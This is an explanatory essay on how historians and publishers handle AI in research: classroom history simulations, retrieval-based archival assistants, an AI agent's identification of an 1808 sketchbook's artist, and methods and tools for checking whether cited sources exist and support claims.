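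Benjamin Breen, a historian at the University of California, Santa Cruz, has his students play through a simulation and then fact-check its details and criticise its perspective, according to Willison in *Simulating History with ChatGPT*. Breen told *Reason* that the main thing is "being radically skeptical about the source text". In his medieval course, students could play a traveller in Damascus, an apothecary in Paris or a city councillor in Pistoia during the plague of 1348.

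The Damascus prompt in Breen's *Medieval Plague Simulator* asks for real primary sources and supplies passages from two, by Ibn Battuta and Ibn al-Wardi. In the accompanying trial run, a doctor quotes the Persian physician Avicenna as saying "Health is the greatest possession", part of a saying that circulates online under Lao Tzu's name. Another doctor credits the physician al-Razi with a maxim usually attributed to William Osler, who died in 1919, about treating the patient who has the disease. This second doctor is Ibn al-Khatib, a real writer on the plague, but he lived in Granada, at the other end of the Mediterranean from Damascus.

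The game also changes the source it was given. Ibn Battuta describes a three-day public fast that ended with people gathering in the Great Mosque. In the game, a doctor recommends the fast to a patient because he has no medicine to offer, and there is no religious gathering.

A student could find the first three problems with a few searches and the fourth by reading the passage in the prompt. The trial run would therefore work very well as an assignment, but a student who only played the game might believe for years that Avicenna said something he probably never said.

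For a later simulation, Breen had the model build its characters around a primary source that the teacher pastes in. His *2023 HistoryLens Prompt* (2023) also includes a command that makes the model invent any character's inner monologue from the previous day. Most of the students' comments were positive. One wrote that the activity had taken them "into the everyday life of people a long time ago", and another complained that the model made their character the hero whatever they did. The comments show that students enjoyed the exercise, but they don't show how much history the students learned or whether they could tell it from the fiction.

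### Labels, sources and corrections

A simulation's labels partly determine whether it misleads. A general notice that a persona is AI, like Thucydides' warning about his speeches, does not show which words are invented. SchoolAI's bracketed notes are better because they at least separate factual context from the character's voice. A stricter design would mark each statement as a quotation, a paraphrase or an invention.

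Teachers who used SchoolAI's historical figures told the company that they sometimes wanted direct citations. If a persona had to give a diary date for every claim about its life, students could look up the entry, and a missing date would be a warning sign. A model can also invent dates, so students would still need the diary to check them.

The task students are given matters most, because they will seldom find errors if they have no reason to look for them. A teacher could pick five claims from a simulation and ask students to find evidence for each, say which are reasonable inferences, and rewrite the ones that fail. Historians ask roughly the same questions of a reconstruction. It helps if students do the reading first, as the York students did, and if the teacher chooses a subject whose sources they can get.

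Some objections remain even with good labels and a careful assignment. Makhortykh cites International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance guidance against role-play in which learners imagine they were directly involved in the Holocaust. When a chatbot speaks as a victim, the pupil asks questions instead of playing the part, but the exercise can trivialise suffering in the same way. There is also little reason to take this risk with Anne Frank, since pupils can read her diary.

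## Grounding answers in retrieved documents

A chatbot that had to find a passage in Anne Frank's diary before answering would have less room to invent her thoughts in Bergen-Belsen, because the diary stops before her arrest. In retrieval grounding, which developers usually call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model searches a chosen set of documents and answers from the results, with references that readers can check. How well this protects against invented detail depends on which documents the system can search and on several steps that readers never see.

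### From a box of letters to an answer

In a letter of 5 July 1863, Eastman Johnson told Jervis McEntee that he was going down to Gettysburg the next night. Suppose a library builds an assistant for the collection that holds this letter, and a user asks when Johnson visited the battlefield.

The staff have to decide what to scan long before anyone asks the assistant a question. Few archives can scan everything, and their choices often repeat older decisions about whose papers were worth keeping. If the library scans the painters' letters but not their account books, the assistant cannot use a hotel bill that would settle the question.

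Software then converts the scans to text. If it reads "Gettysburg" as "Gettysbury", a search for the exact word will miss the letter. In an extreme case of this problem, the search tools missed most of the older articles in *Weather* because those scans had no searchable text.

Developers split each document into passages, often a few hundred words long, because short passages are easier to match to a question and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. But a letter usually has its date at the top and its signature at the bottom, so a sentence about Gettysburg from the middle can end up in a passage with no author or date. Developers can prevent this by attaching the letter's catalogue description to every passage, provided the description is correct.

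Another model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same for the question. The system then compares the two lists, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's list and p is the passage's. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (1, 2) and Johnson's letter is (2, 3), their similarity is 8 / (√5 × √13), or about 0.99. A bill for picture frames at (3, 1) has a similarity of 5 / (√5 × √10), or about 0.71, so the letter ranks first.

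The score measures how closely a passage matches the subject of the question, so a passage can score highly without containing the answer. Another painter's account of his own visit to Gettysburg might easily outrank Johnson's letter. Embeddings also handle names and shelfmarks poorly, so many systems add a keyword search.

The system passes the best matches, perhaps ten passages, to the model. Unless developers set a minimum score, it will pass on ten even when none is relevant. If a user asks for Johnson's nonexistent second letter about the dead horses, the model would then receive ten real letters about something else. It may respond that none of them fits, or it may piece together an answer from them.

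Finally, the model receives the question, the passages and an instruction to answer only from those passages and cite each one it uses. It might write, "Johnson visited the Gettysburg battlefield on 6 July 1863", with a link to the letter. The letter is real, and the model has correctly converted "tomorrow night" to a date. But Johnson was describing a plan, and the letter doesn't show that he carried it out. A user who checks only that the link works will not notice that the claim is unsupported.

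A search that finds nothing can lead to a different error. The assistant might answer that Johnson never went to Gettysburg, when it could properly report only that it found no mention of a visit in the scanned letters. This winter, an assistant limited to the ICRC's online records would find nothing from the Spanish Civil War files that are away for scanning, but in a few years it might fully answer a question that depends on them.

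Losses at each step multiply. Take some invented but plausible figures, in which an archive has scanned half of the relevant records, 90% of the scans have usable text, the search finds 80% of those, and the model reports 90% of what it receives correctly. The share of the relevant evidence that reaches the user intact is then

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.324

or about a third. A perfect model would raise it only to 36%, whereas scanning everything would raise it to about 65%. An archive that already has a good model may therefore gain more from a better scanner.

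### Three assistants

Several large archives have built or tried systems of this kind. The European Parliament Archives offer Archibot, which runs on Anthropic's Claude. According to figures from 2024, it wrote each answer from at most ten documents, chosen from about 75,000 files that had passed a quality check, roughly 5% of the approximately 1.5 million available.

In 2025 its web page invited questions about the years 1952 to 1994 and about debates from 1999 to 2004. Parliament's inquiry into mad cow disease took place in 1996 and 1997, between those two periods. A student who asked about the inquiry and got an answer with little detail might conclude that Parliament had taken little interest in the disease.

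The National Library of Luxembourg has an assistant called Chat on eLuxemburgensia, its site for digitised newspapers and other publications. The library suggests asking it to "summarize what happened on 1 January 1944". Germany occupied Luxembourg at the time and controlled its press, so a summary of that day's newspapers would largely describe what the occupiers allowed people to read. A newspaper dated 1 January also mostly reports events from the previous day or earlier. A historian would allow for both, but a user who asks this question will probably take the reply as an account of that day's events.

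The US National Archives planned a chatbot pilot called Archie AI. In training materials that staff circulated internally, the chatbot described itself as an "Expert Archivist", which dismayed some archivists. One sample question in an internal demonstration was how John F. Kennedy's assassination affected the Cold War. The archives hold US government records, so a search would find Moscow's reaction mainly as American officials reported it. Even a historian with both sides' records would have to argue for an answer, because no record can show how the Cold War would have gone if Kennedy had lived.

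Like other chatbots, such assistants tend to give the main point first, then a list of supporting points with references, then a summary. Some answers include a useful note that the documents may be biased or that the answer relies on them alone.

### Finding a document and interpreting it

Critics argue that archival assistants blur two jobs, finding documents and interpreting them. They have few complaints about how the assistants find documents. Someone looking for evidence of hunger in a city can describe the subject in ordinary language and get letters about bread queues, stolen coal and a sick child. None of these letters contains the word "hunger", and catalogues and keyword searches are bad at finding such material.

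Interpreting records takes more steps than retrieving them. A historian decides which records to consult and why, asks who made each one and for what purpose, compares them with others, and considers what other historians have concluded. An assistant goes from a question to a finished paragraph, and the user sees only that paragraph and its references, not why the system chose those documents or what others would have added.

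Institutions and companies add to the confusion by the way they promote the assistants. The European Parliament announced on its website that its archives "now speak directly to citizens". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, wrote that Archibot was "transforming what once took weeks of archival research into seconds of discovery". Under the announcement on LinkedIn, one commenter praised Archibot for making history available in a form that was "not filtered, not opinionated". In fact, officials wrote the documents, archivists selected them, other staff decided which to digitise, and software chose ten of them.

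One objection is that these problems are not new. People misread archives long before chatbots, and keyword search also steers researchers towards some records and away from others. The critics reply that assistants make the old misunderstanding more damaging, because they make more errors than human experts and are harder to inspect. The point about errors will weaken as models improve. The point about inspection is stronger, because even a model that made no mistakes with its ten documents would leave the user with no idea what the rest contained.

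The critics propose that archives state, next to the search box and in their publicity, how many documents the assistant can search and how many it uses for each answer. They also want archives to distinguish requests for material from questions about the past, and to warn that answers to questions about the past need much more checking. They would drop slogans such as "Ask the Archives" and call the output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer. They want archives to publish how they built and tested the system, and to consider whether a chatbot is the right design, since a list of sources would at least not look like a conclusion.

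Changing a label is easy, but users will probably get used to "document synthesis" as quickly as to any other label. Stating how many files were searched would help more, because "I searched 75,000 of 1.5 million files and found nothing" is hard to mistake for "nothing happened". A Portuguese project for Lisbon's overseas archive, the Arquivo Histórico Ultramarino, lets researchers download their conversations with its assistant, so a historian can keep the exact question and reply with their research notes.

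### How often the references support the answer

Few accuracy figures exist for archival assistants. It is also unclear how much their answers vary between users, though a small change in a question's wording can change which passages the model receives.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested retrieval in legal research. It put more than 200 questions to AI tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which searched the companies' legal databases before answering. Some legal publishers had advertised retrieval as a way to eliminate hallucinations. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, counting both false answers and answers whose sources did not support them. GPT-4 without the databases did worse, so retrieval helped, but less than advertised.

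Wu and colleagues (2025) measured support more directly in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, checking medical answers statement by statement against the sources that models cited. When GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its statements still lacked support from the cited source, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

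Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the percentages may well be lower now. But court rulings and medical articles are mostly printed, dated and online, while an archive of handwritten letters gives a retrieval system far more chances to fail before the model starts writing.

### An agent follows a footnote

The assistants described so far usually search one collection once and then answer, but an AI agent can keep searching and move from one collection to another. The best-documented example in historical research is Humphries's attempt, begun in 2022, to identify the maker of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook at Yale's Beinecke Library.

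The artist began the book in March 1808 with the coast of Newfoundland, seen from a passing ship. Scenes of Lower Canada follow, including Sir John Johnson's house near Montreal, the fortifications at Chambly and some churches. A picture of Chaudière Falls, at what is now Ottawa, is dated 8 June. The captions are short and the handwriting is unusual, with capitals that stretch forward under the line and long-tailed d's that curl back around the whole word.

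*GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026), from the news site Radar Digital, reports that thirty-four pages of the album have drawings or watercolours and that only three of the pictures are dated. The pictures follow a route from Montreal towards Lake Superior that thousands of people travelled in the early nineteenth century, so the route alone could not identify the author.

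Humphries had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. He gave it a digital copy of the sketchbook and asked it to investigate. Its answer, 22 minutes later, was that the artist was probably Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, Viscount of Chabot. Chabot (1780–1875) was a French aristocrat who had served in the British Army and spent part of 1808 in Canada.

The first clue came from the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader. On 6 June 1808 he recorded that Chabot had left for the interior with William McGillivray and William McKay. The artist was at Chaudière Falls two days later, which is consistent with Chabot's departure. But Chabot had at least two companions, and other parties used the same route, so at this point he was only a good candidate for the artist.

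The agent then found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis by the historian Juliette Reboul that mentioned a diary Chabot kept on his journey. The diary survived on microfilm in the Lafayette Collection, and Cleveland State University had copies. Humphries ordered reproductions on the agent's recommendation and read them himself.

He found that the places and dates matched the sketchbook. The handwriting looked identical to him, though he told an interviewer he was no expert, according to Geekweek Interia's *Tajemnica sprzed 200 lat rozwiązana w 22 minuty. AI zidentyfikowała autora szkicownika* (2026; roughly, "A 200-year-old mystery solved in 22 minutes"). The strongest evidence was the entry for 18 June 1808, in which Chabot recorded his arrival at Fort St. Joseph, wrote "I made a sketch", and described the view of the fort that appears in the sketchbook.

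Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. One of Chabot's companions could have drawn the fort on the same day, but would not have written captions in Chabot's hand. An amateur's handwriting comparison would be weak evidence alone, but is much stronger when the writer also describes making the picture. A handwriting specialist could still usefully check the match.

Anyone can also check Humphries's whole argument by looking up Frobisher's entry, Reboul's footnote and Chabot's diary, and may decide that it is wrong. Abbattista could not check the Hugo letter this way, because none of the sources that ChatGPT named for it contained the letter.

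A retrieval system limited to Yale's collections would probably have failed here, because the evidence was in a Montreal trader's diary, a footnote in a thesis and a reel of microfilm in Ohio. The agent needed only an online reference to the diary, after which a person could order the copies. Historians have always worked this way, and much other undigitised material is also mentioned in footnotes and catalogues.

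Humphries repeated the task with Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which took about 35 minutes. It also named Chabot but did not find the diary. The two models' agreement adds little evidence, since both may have relied on Frobisher's entry. A historian who had used only Fable 5.2 would have had the right name but too little evidence to print it as more than a suggestion.

The 22 minutes cover the agent's search but not the time Humphries spent obtaining and reading the diary. Humphries told Business Insider that a Yale librarian welcomed the identification but that the university had not yet acted on it, according to *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026) (roughly, "Historian who used AI to identify a 200-year-old sketchbook's maker says AI has limits"), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

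People also introduced an error while reporting the story. Geekweek Interia places the footnote in Humphries's own doctoral thesis instead of Reboul's, so a reader who trusted its account would search the wrong dissertation.

### The curators who already had the name

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, praised the model for solving a major historical mystery that two museum workers had already solved. Radar Digital also wrote that the mystery had gone unsolved for more than two centuries.

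In *The Implications of Fast History*, Humphries (2026) reports that Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park in Ontario, contacted him after reading the first post. Two years earlier, Zettek and his colleague Shawn Patterson had identified Chabot as the artist while preparing a museum exhibit. Zettek later found the diary. They had not published the discovery or posted it online, and people could see the exhibit only in person.

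Humphries had unknowingly helped start their investigation. He had visited Fort St. Joseph in 2019 and noticed how few pictures of it survived from the period. When he received scans of the sketchbook, he saw that the artist had labelled many of the fort's buildings, which could help explain ruins that archaeologists had uncovered. He wrote to Parks Canada in December 2022 and sent the image and its Yale reference the following month. A historian at the fort passed the material on that winter. Humphries heard nothing more, and when he returned in the summer of 2026 and did not see the drawing on display, he assumed it had not been very important.

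The curators' work makes the identification more credible. They reached the same name and diary by what Humphries describes as a remarkably similar process, and they had not posted their answer online, so the model could not have copied it from the web.

It also shows how easily someone can assume that something doesn't exist because it isn't online. Humphries had deliberately looked for a problem with no existing solution online, and he found one, but the solution existed in a museum. Concluding from an empty index that an event never happened is the same mistake, and here an experienced historian made it about the present. He corrected it promptly and wrote the sequel partly to give Zettek and Patterson credit. When an agent reports a discovery as new, this usually shows only that it found no earlier account in the places it could search.

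### Whether other historical problems are like this one

Some historians objected that the sketchbook was not typical of their work. Humphries answers that Zettek and Patterson were professional public historians working on the same question, so the sketchbook represents at least one kind of work historians do. He also points out that when AI first solved problems posed by Paul Erdős, mathematicians dismissed the solutions as untypical, and that AI then went on to harder problems.

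His answer is convincing but limited. Curators and archivists spend a great deal of time identifying who made things, and a tool that does it in minutes would matter to them. But who drew the fort is a question with one right answer, which a diary entry can settle. A diary entry could not settle Davis and Finlay's argument about Bertrande de Rols in the same way unless she had written it herself, and even then historians would ask why she wrote it.

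In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) suggests using current models for questions that experts have already identified and that call for the models' strengths, such as reading many languages, searching large datasets or writing custom code. The data should be fully digitised and, most important for him, someone must be able to prove or disprove the answer. He has used GPT-6 and Opus 5.5 to trace alchemical knowledge and decode seventeenth-century letters, and thinks historians working in groups with such models would make many advances. He says this was not true as recently as last year.

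The sketchbook meets most of these conditions, but not the digitisation condition, because the decisive diary was on microfilm. This suggests that Breen's condition may be too strict when a person is willing to order copies. Because the diary wasn't digitised, the proof depended on Reboul, who had mentioned it in a footnote, and on whoever had made her thesis available to the agent.

Humphries is more cautious than some of his admirers. He told Business Insider that a person could have done the same research, but would have had to check each of the hundreds of people mentioned in the documents. Few historians would spend years on that for one obscure sketchbook. He also said he is more ambivalent about AI than people suppose, and he does not use it to write.

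In the sequel he treats speed as the main lesson. But the contrast between 22 minutes and several years compares a computer's working time with the calendar time of people who also had a museum to run. Nobody has reported how many hours Zettek and Patterson spent. Even so, the agent was almost certainly much faster, and it could have searched for another artist the same afternoon.

Humphries chose a bounded question, knew enough about the fur trade to judge the answer, and could obtain the diary. His success does not show how often the same agent would name the wrong traveller if the right one had left no diary, or whether it would report in that case that the evidence did not point to anyone. A wrong attribution, stated confidently and with a footnote to a real source, could mislead a library for years.

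Unpublished discoveries like Zettek and Patterson's would make a good test. Museums and archives have many identifications in internal files and exhibition labels that no model could have found online. Researchers could collect fifty of them, add fifty objects whose makers specialists have failed to identify despite long searches, and give all hundred to an agent. They could then count the right names, the wrong names and the "I don't know" answers, and check whether the records the agent cited supported each answer.

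## Checking that a source exists and says what is claimed

Readers can check a citation the same way whether an AI agent, a chatbot or a colleague supplied it. They need to find out whether the source is real (an existence check) and whether it says what the citation claims (a support check). For archival material, these checks break down into six smaller questions. Answering them in the order below saves time, because the early ones take minutes and the last may need a specialist.

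| Question | Evidence that settles it | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Does the repository exist? | Its website, a directory of archives, or a reply from its staff | An invented institution or platform |
| Does the reference fit the repository's numbering? | The catalogue, and other references to the same collection | A number in the wrong format, or a leaf beyond the end of the volume |
| Does the finding aid list the item? | An entry for the item itself, or an archivist's answer | A plausible number with nothing under it |
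| Does the item contain the words? | The page, or a clear image of it | An invented letter in a real folder, a misattribution, altered words |
| Do the words support the claim? | The whole document, and other records of the same event | A genuine quotation used to prove something else |
| Is the document authentic? | Its provenance, handwriting and materials | A forgery |

### Two footnotes, checked step by step

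Two hypothetical footnotes cite letters from Eastman Johnson to Jervis McEntee. The first cites a letter of 12 July 1863 about the dead horses at Gettysburg, but a chatbot invented the letter and its box and folder number. The second quotes Johnson's real letter of 5 July, "I am going down to Gettysburg tomorrow night", as proof that he was on the battlefield on 6 July.

Beinecke Library exists, so both footnotes pass the first check, which a reference to the invented International Humanitarian Digital Repository would fail. Both probably fit the library's numbering too. A chatbot can copy a collection's call number from a published footnote and add a low box number, so checking the numbering would catch only a careless invention, such as box 300 in a collection of sixty boxes.

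The finding aid can show that the letter of 12 July is missing only if it lists letters one by one. If it lists only folders, the invented letter will still seem plausible, because a folder of Johnson's correspondence is where such a letter would be. A reference number that is missing from the finding aid may also be an old one, and the ICRC suggests looking into a reference's administrative history before deciding that it is false.

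The folder contains no letter of 12 July. A librarian checks the neighbouring folders for a misfiled sheet and finds none, so the footnote fails. The last two questions no longer apply, since there is no letter to interpret or authenticate. Someone who skipped the folder and asked only whether the letter supported the claim would have been reassured, because the chatbot composed the letter to fit the claim. The provenance would also have looked sound, because the collection is real.

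The letter of 5 July is in its folder and contains the quoted sentence word for word. But it records only a plan, so it doesn't support the footnote's claim that Johnson made the trip. The footnote also needs a dated sketch or a later letter showing that he went. A specialist could check whether the 5 July letter is genuine by comparing the handwriting with Johnson's other letters and tracing its past owners, but even a genuine letter would show only that he planned to go.

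Historians usually trust that a document held in an archive is authentic. They need to be more careful with one that has newly surfaced, especially if it is convenient. In 1983 the German magazine *Stern* began publishing what it believed were Hitler's diaries. Anyone who opened the volumes could have found the published words in them, but the volumes were forgeries, and laboratory tests found that they contained materials made after the war.

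### What a failed search proves

Often nobody can open the folder, and the reader has only a search that found nothing. How much this proves depends on how often people ask for invented items and how often the search misses real ones. If p is the share of requested items that are invented and m is the share of real items that the search misses, then

probability of invention after a failed search = p / (p + (1 − p) × m)

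Consider a hypothetical archive where 30% of requested items are invented and the catalogue misses 20% of real ones. Of 100 requests, all 30 for invented items would fail, and so would 14 of the 70 for real items. After a failed search, the chance that the item is invented would be 30/44, or about 68%. That would justify a warning to the reader but not an accusation, since nearly a third of the failures concern real documents.

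A second search that also misses 20% of real items, independently of the first, would leave only 2.8 of those 14 unfound and raise the chance that the item was invented to 30/32.8, or about 91%. But searches are seldom independent. If the second search missed 80% of the real items that the first had missed, the chance would reach only about 73%. For example, if nobody has described the box that holds a letter, another search of the same catalogue under a different spelling will fail for the same reason, and having an archivist look in the box would be much more informative.

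The origin of the reference matters just as much. If it comes from a careful monograph and only 2% of such references are false, there is about a 9% chance that it was invented after a search in the same catalogue fails to find it. An archivist therefore has a practical reason to ask readers where they found a reference.

A contradiction is better evidence that a source is invented than any number of failed searches. Denny and Luxton-Reilly looked up 904 doubtful references in Semantic Scholar, a large index of research, and found no title match for 239. They counted a reference as invented only if repeated manual searches also failed and one of its details was provably false. Historians can apply the same standard to a letter dated after its writer's death, or to one in a newspaper that had already closed. *The Liberator*, for example, had closed by the time Victor Hugo supposedly wrote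 to it.

### How automated checkers perform

Automated checkers run such searches in bulk for published works. A checker extracts the reference list from a file, splits each reference into author, title, year and other fields, and looks for a match in several indexes. These usually include Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, and OpenAlex, a free index of scholarship. The program scores how closely the details agree and flags poor matches for a person to check.

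In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong DOIs, mismatched authors, and works they could not verify.

| Checker | Problem references missed, out of 33 | Sound references flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
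| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

In Badalova and Mayr's test, RefChecker was the best at finding problems, but it also flagged half of the sound references. That would be tolerable in a document where a third of the references are bad, but most documents have a much smaller share. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used RefChecker, which they had built, on the proceedings of four leading computer science conferences and found that usually fewer than 1% of references were hallucinated. If 100 of 10,000 references were bad and RefChecker performed as it did in the test, it would flag about 97 of them along with roughly 5,000 sound ones. It probably does better in practice, because the full system searches the web again for unresolved references and its builders ignored minor errors. Badalova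 and Mayr's test was also small, and 26 of its 33 problems were in one document.

Many false alarms occur because software misreads the file. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) traces some to text recognition errors and to references split in the wrong places, but adds that such failures rarely occur in a row. Several flags in one paper are therefore stronger evidence of invented references than a single flag.

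Checking the DOI alone is not enough to show whether a source is real. According to *MuninAI* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch found that the DOI was consistently the least accurate field in reference data for 931 papers. A real article can be cited with a bad DOI, as in an example from Research Information's *The fake citation landscape*, which lists typing errors and replaced DOIs among the possible causes. A working DOI may also lead to a different article from the one cited. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) distinguishes wholly invented references, which a lookup often exposes, from blends of real and false details. A blend that pairs a real title with the wrong authors will pass a checker that looks only at titles.

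Large audits need several more layers of checking. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes how Topaz's team compared each reference with the PubMed or Crossref record for its identifier. The team filtered the mismatches, then searched four databases for the remaining references. It labeled a reference fabricated only if it was in none of the four, and 91% of those labels were correct. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (roughly, "Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"), that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. The team found 4,046 fabricated references among the roughly 97 million it checked, whereas an error rate of one in a thousand would have produced about 97,000 false alarms.

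Some real references never match any record, so in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Yin and colleagues measured how many failed to match before chatbots became common and counted only the later excess as hallucinated. This gives a reasonable total but cannot identify which references are false. Zhao and colleagues also accepted a work with no record of its own if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that others had cited it. That rule avoids rejecting real but unindexed works, but it would also accept an invented work whose citation enough people had copied, like the ghost reference that Tay investigated.

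People still have to make the final decision. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that *Nature*'s news team used a commercial checker, Veracity, to rank more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious they looked. The team then checked the top 100 by hand, following each link or DOI, searching the web, and finally looking in the cited journal's archive. It confirmed that 65 contained at least one invalid reference. Another 22 had references to genuine works, and 13 remained unclear, partly because they cited regional journals in languages other than English. Historians often cite such journals, so their real references may be more likely to be wrongly suspected.

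### Which publishers use them

Many publishers now screen submissions. Naddaf and Quill report that IOP Publishing runs Veracity on submissions to all the journals it owns, and that Frontiers built its own system, which flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts. According to 李 and 梅, spokespeople for the *Science* journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* said they had checking tools, while PLOS was still exploring them. The machine-learning conference ICLR had the company GPTZero screen more than 700,000 citations, of which 9,000 needed a manual check.

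Most of these systems began by checking whether sources exist, but some now try to check whether sources support the claims that cite them. Hansen (2026), in *Grounded AI Partners with Silverchair to Bring Veracity’s Citation Analysis*, announces that Veracity will run such support checks as part of ScholarOne, which journals use to receive manuscripts. This is a company's description of its product, not a test of it.

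In *Agent Skill*, Turner (2026) wrote instructions that let an AI agent look up each reference, find the full text where it can, and compare the relevant passage with the sentence that cites it. In his own draft, the agent found that he had cited a 2009 article on combining teaching with research where he meant a 2007 article on collaboration by the same two authors. Checking only that the cited article existed would have missed this mistake. Queen and Zou found that recent models rarely invent published references, so errors like Turner's may soon make up a larger share of what checkers find.

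### Why they do little for manuscripts

Crossref doesn't list Johnson's letters, so a checker that searched it for the real letter of 5 July and the invented one of 12 July would find neither. In the formula above, m is then 1. If the chance that a letter was invented was 30% before the search, it is still 30% afterwards. The checker can only flag every archival footnote or ignore them all, and neither helps a reader tell real sources from invented ones.

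The large audits mostly leave out archival footnotes. Topaz's team verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, about 97 million of 126 million, and Zhao and colleagues used a language model to remove entries that did not look like academic references. A history article could therefore pass a similar check even if no one had looked at its archival footnotes. Library catalogues help with older books, which may have no DOI, but Badalova and Mayr name no general library catalogue among the databases the five checkers use.

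An AI agent could do better where finding aids are online. It could confirm that the repository exists, check the reference against the repository's numbering, and look for the folder in the finding aid. Nobody appears to have measured how reliably agents do this. A person still has to read the folder if the repository hasn't scanned it.

### Checking a sample

A publisher that cannot check every quotation might check some. Steven Rosenbaum's book on truth, in which 26 quotations failed, suggests realistic numbers for an example. Assume that a book has exactly 400 quotations, that 26 are bad, and that an editor picks 20 at random. The chance that all 20 are sound is

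(374/400) × (373/399) × … × (355/381) ≈ 0.25

so the editor has about a 75% chance of finding at least one bad quotation. To raise this to 95%, the editor would have to check 43.

Finding one bad quotation in a sample does not locate the rest. A sample of 20 contains 1.3 bad quotations on average, which leaves about 25 in the book. Even an editor who had checked 399 of the 400 would face a 6.5% chance that the last one was bad. The sample is useful mainly for deciding whether to check everything. Retraction Watch's *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references* (2026) describes an ecologist who could not find one study that a book chapter cited, so she checked the other references and found at least eight that did not exist.

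A clean sample is weaker evidence when errors are rare. If only 3 of the 400 quotations were bad, checking 20 would find at least one about 14% of the time. This is a realistic case, since *HalluCitation Matters* found that most affected papers contain only a small number of invented references. An editor should also check every quotation on which the book's main argument depends.

### Who should check, and what it costs

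Authors are in the best position to check, because they should have seen each document already. Howard Bauchner, a medical researcher, argued in a commentary on Topaz's audit that authors bear the responsibility and that a paper with a fabricated reference should be retracted. But even careful authors can miss a false reference. Topaz told 林 that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked all its references because he knew about hallucination. The chatbot had still added a false one, which a journal editor caught.

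Referees are a poor safeguard against invented sources. Russinovich and colleagues found at least two likely hallucinated references in roughly one in twenty peer-reviewed papers from two of the 2025 conferences. Referees are mostly unpaid and read to assess the argument. A referee for a history journal could seldom check an archival footnote without writing to the repository or travelling there.

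Publishers can run the software cheaply. One of Russinovich and colleagues' scans cost about four cents a paper, or $200 for 5,000 papers. The greater burden is the time people spend checking the references it flags. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she checks suspicious references by hand and that in January she rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions because they contained fake references. She does not allow their authors to resubmit. Other publishers may ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions.

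For archival sources, a publisher could ask authors to photograph every document they quote, where the archive allows it, and to submit the photographs for a random sample of quotations. If comparing each quotation with its photograph took ten minutes, which is only a guess, checking 43 would take about seven hours and checking 300 would take 50. Archivists would then need to examine only the disputed items, which seems fair given how many requests for nonexistent records they already receive. Photographs would expose a shelfmark that an author had copied from a chatbot, though they would not prevent deliberate forgery.

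How strictly to treat a failed check depends on how the reference is used. Naddaf and Quill report Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik's argument that a nonexistent citation amounts to data fabrication when the references serve as a study's data, as in a literature review. Historians' documents are their data in much the same way. An invented letter that supports a book's main claim is therefore more serious than an invented article in a list of further reading, even if the author was equally careless with both.

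Checks before publication matter more because corrections afterwards are rare. When Topaz's team published its audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the contamination does not go away when AI improves.

### Asking a second model

A second chatbot asked to check a reference may make the same error as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could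 not identify which one.

An archival number, unlike the answer to a multiple-choice question, can be wrong in thousands of ways, so two models that guess will probably guess differently. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* offers some support for this, since models that invented a reference rarely repeated one already in circulation. It is therefore better to ask the second model where a claim comes from without showing it the first model's reference. If the two give different references, at least one of the references needs checking. A match is more encouraging but could mean that both models learned the same false footnote.

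The question "Is this reference real?" has only two possible answers, so agreement between models is much weaker evidence than it would be for an open-ended question. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) partly addresses this by pairing each claim with its opposite. A historian could ask whether a folder contains a letter of 12 July and, in a new conversation, whether it is true that the folder contains no such letter. A model that says yes to both has contradicted itself. The test will not catch two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one.

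A second model is most useful when it can search, because it may find a catalogue entry or scan that the first one missed. The reader can then open the entry or scan instead of relying on either model.

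## Disclosing the use of AI

Few readers have time to check every footnote in a book. A note on how the author used AI can help them choose which ones to check. If a model transcribed letters cited in the book, readers might start by comparing names and dates with images of the originals. If it only suggested secondary works, which the author then read, they have less reason to worry about the transcriptions.

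A disclosure note also makes it harder for an author to blame the software later. Publishers generally hold authors responsible for AI output whether or not they disclose it, but an author who has signed a statement that a model translated the Latin can hardly claim not to have known about it.

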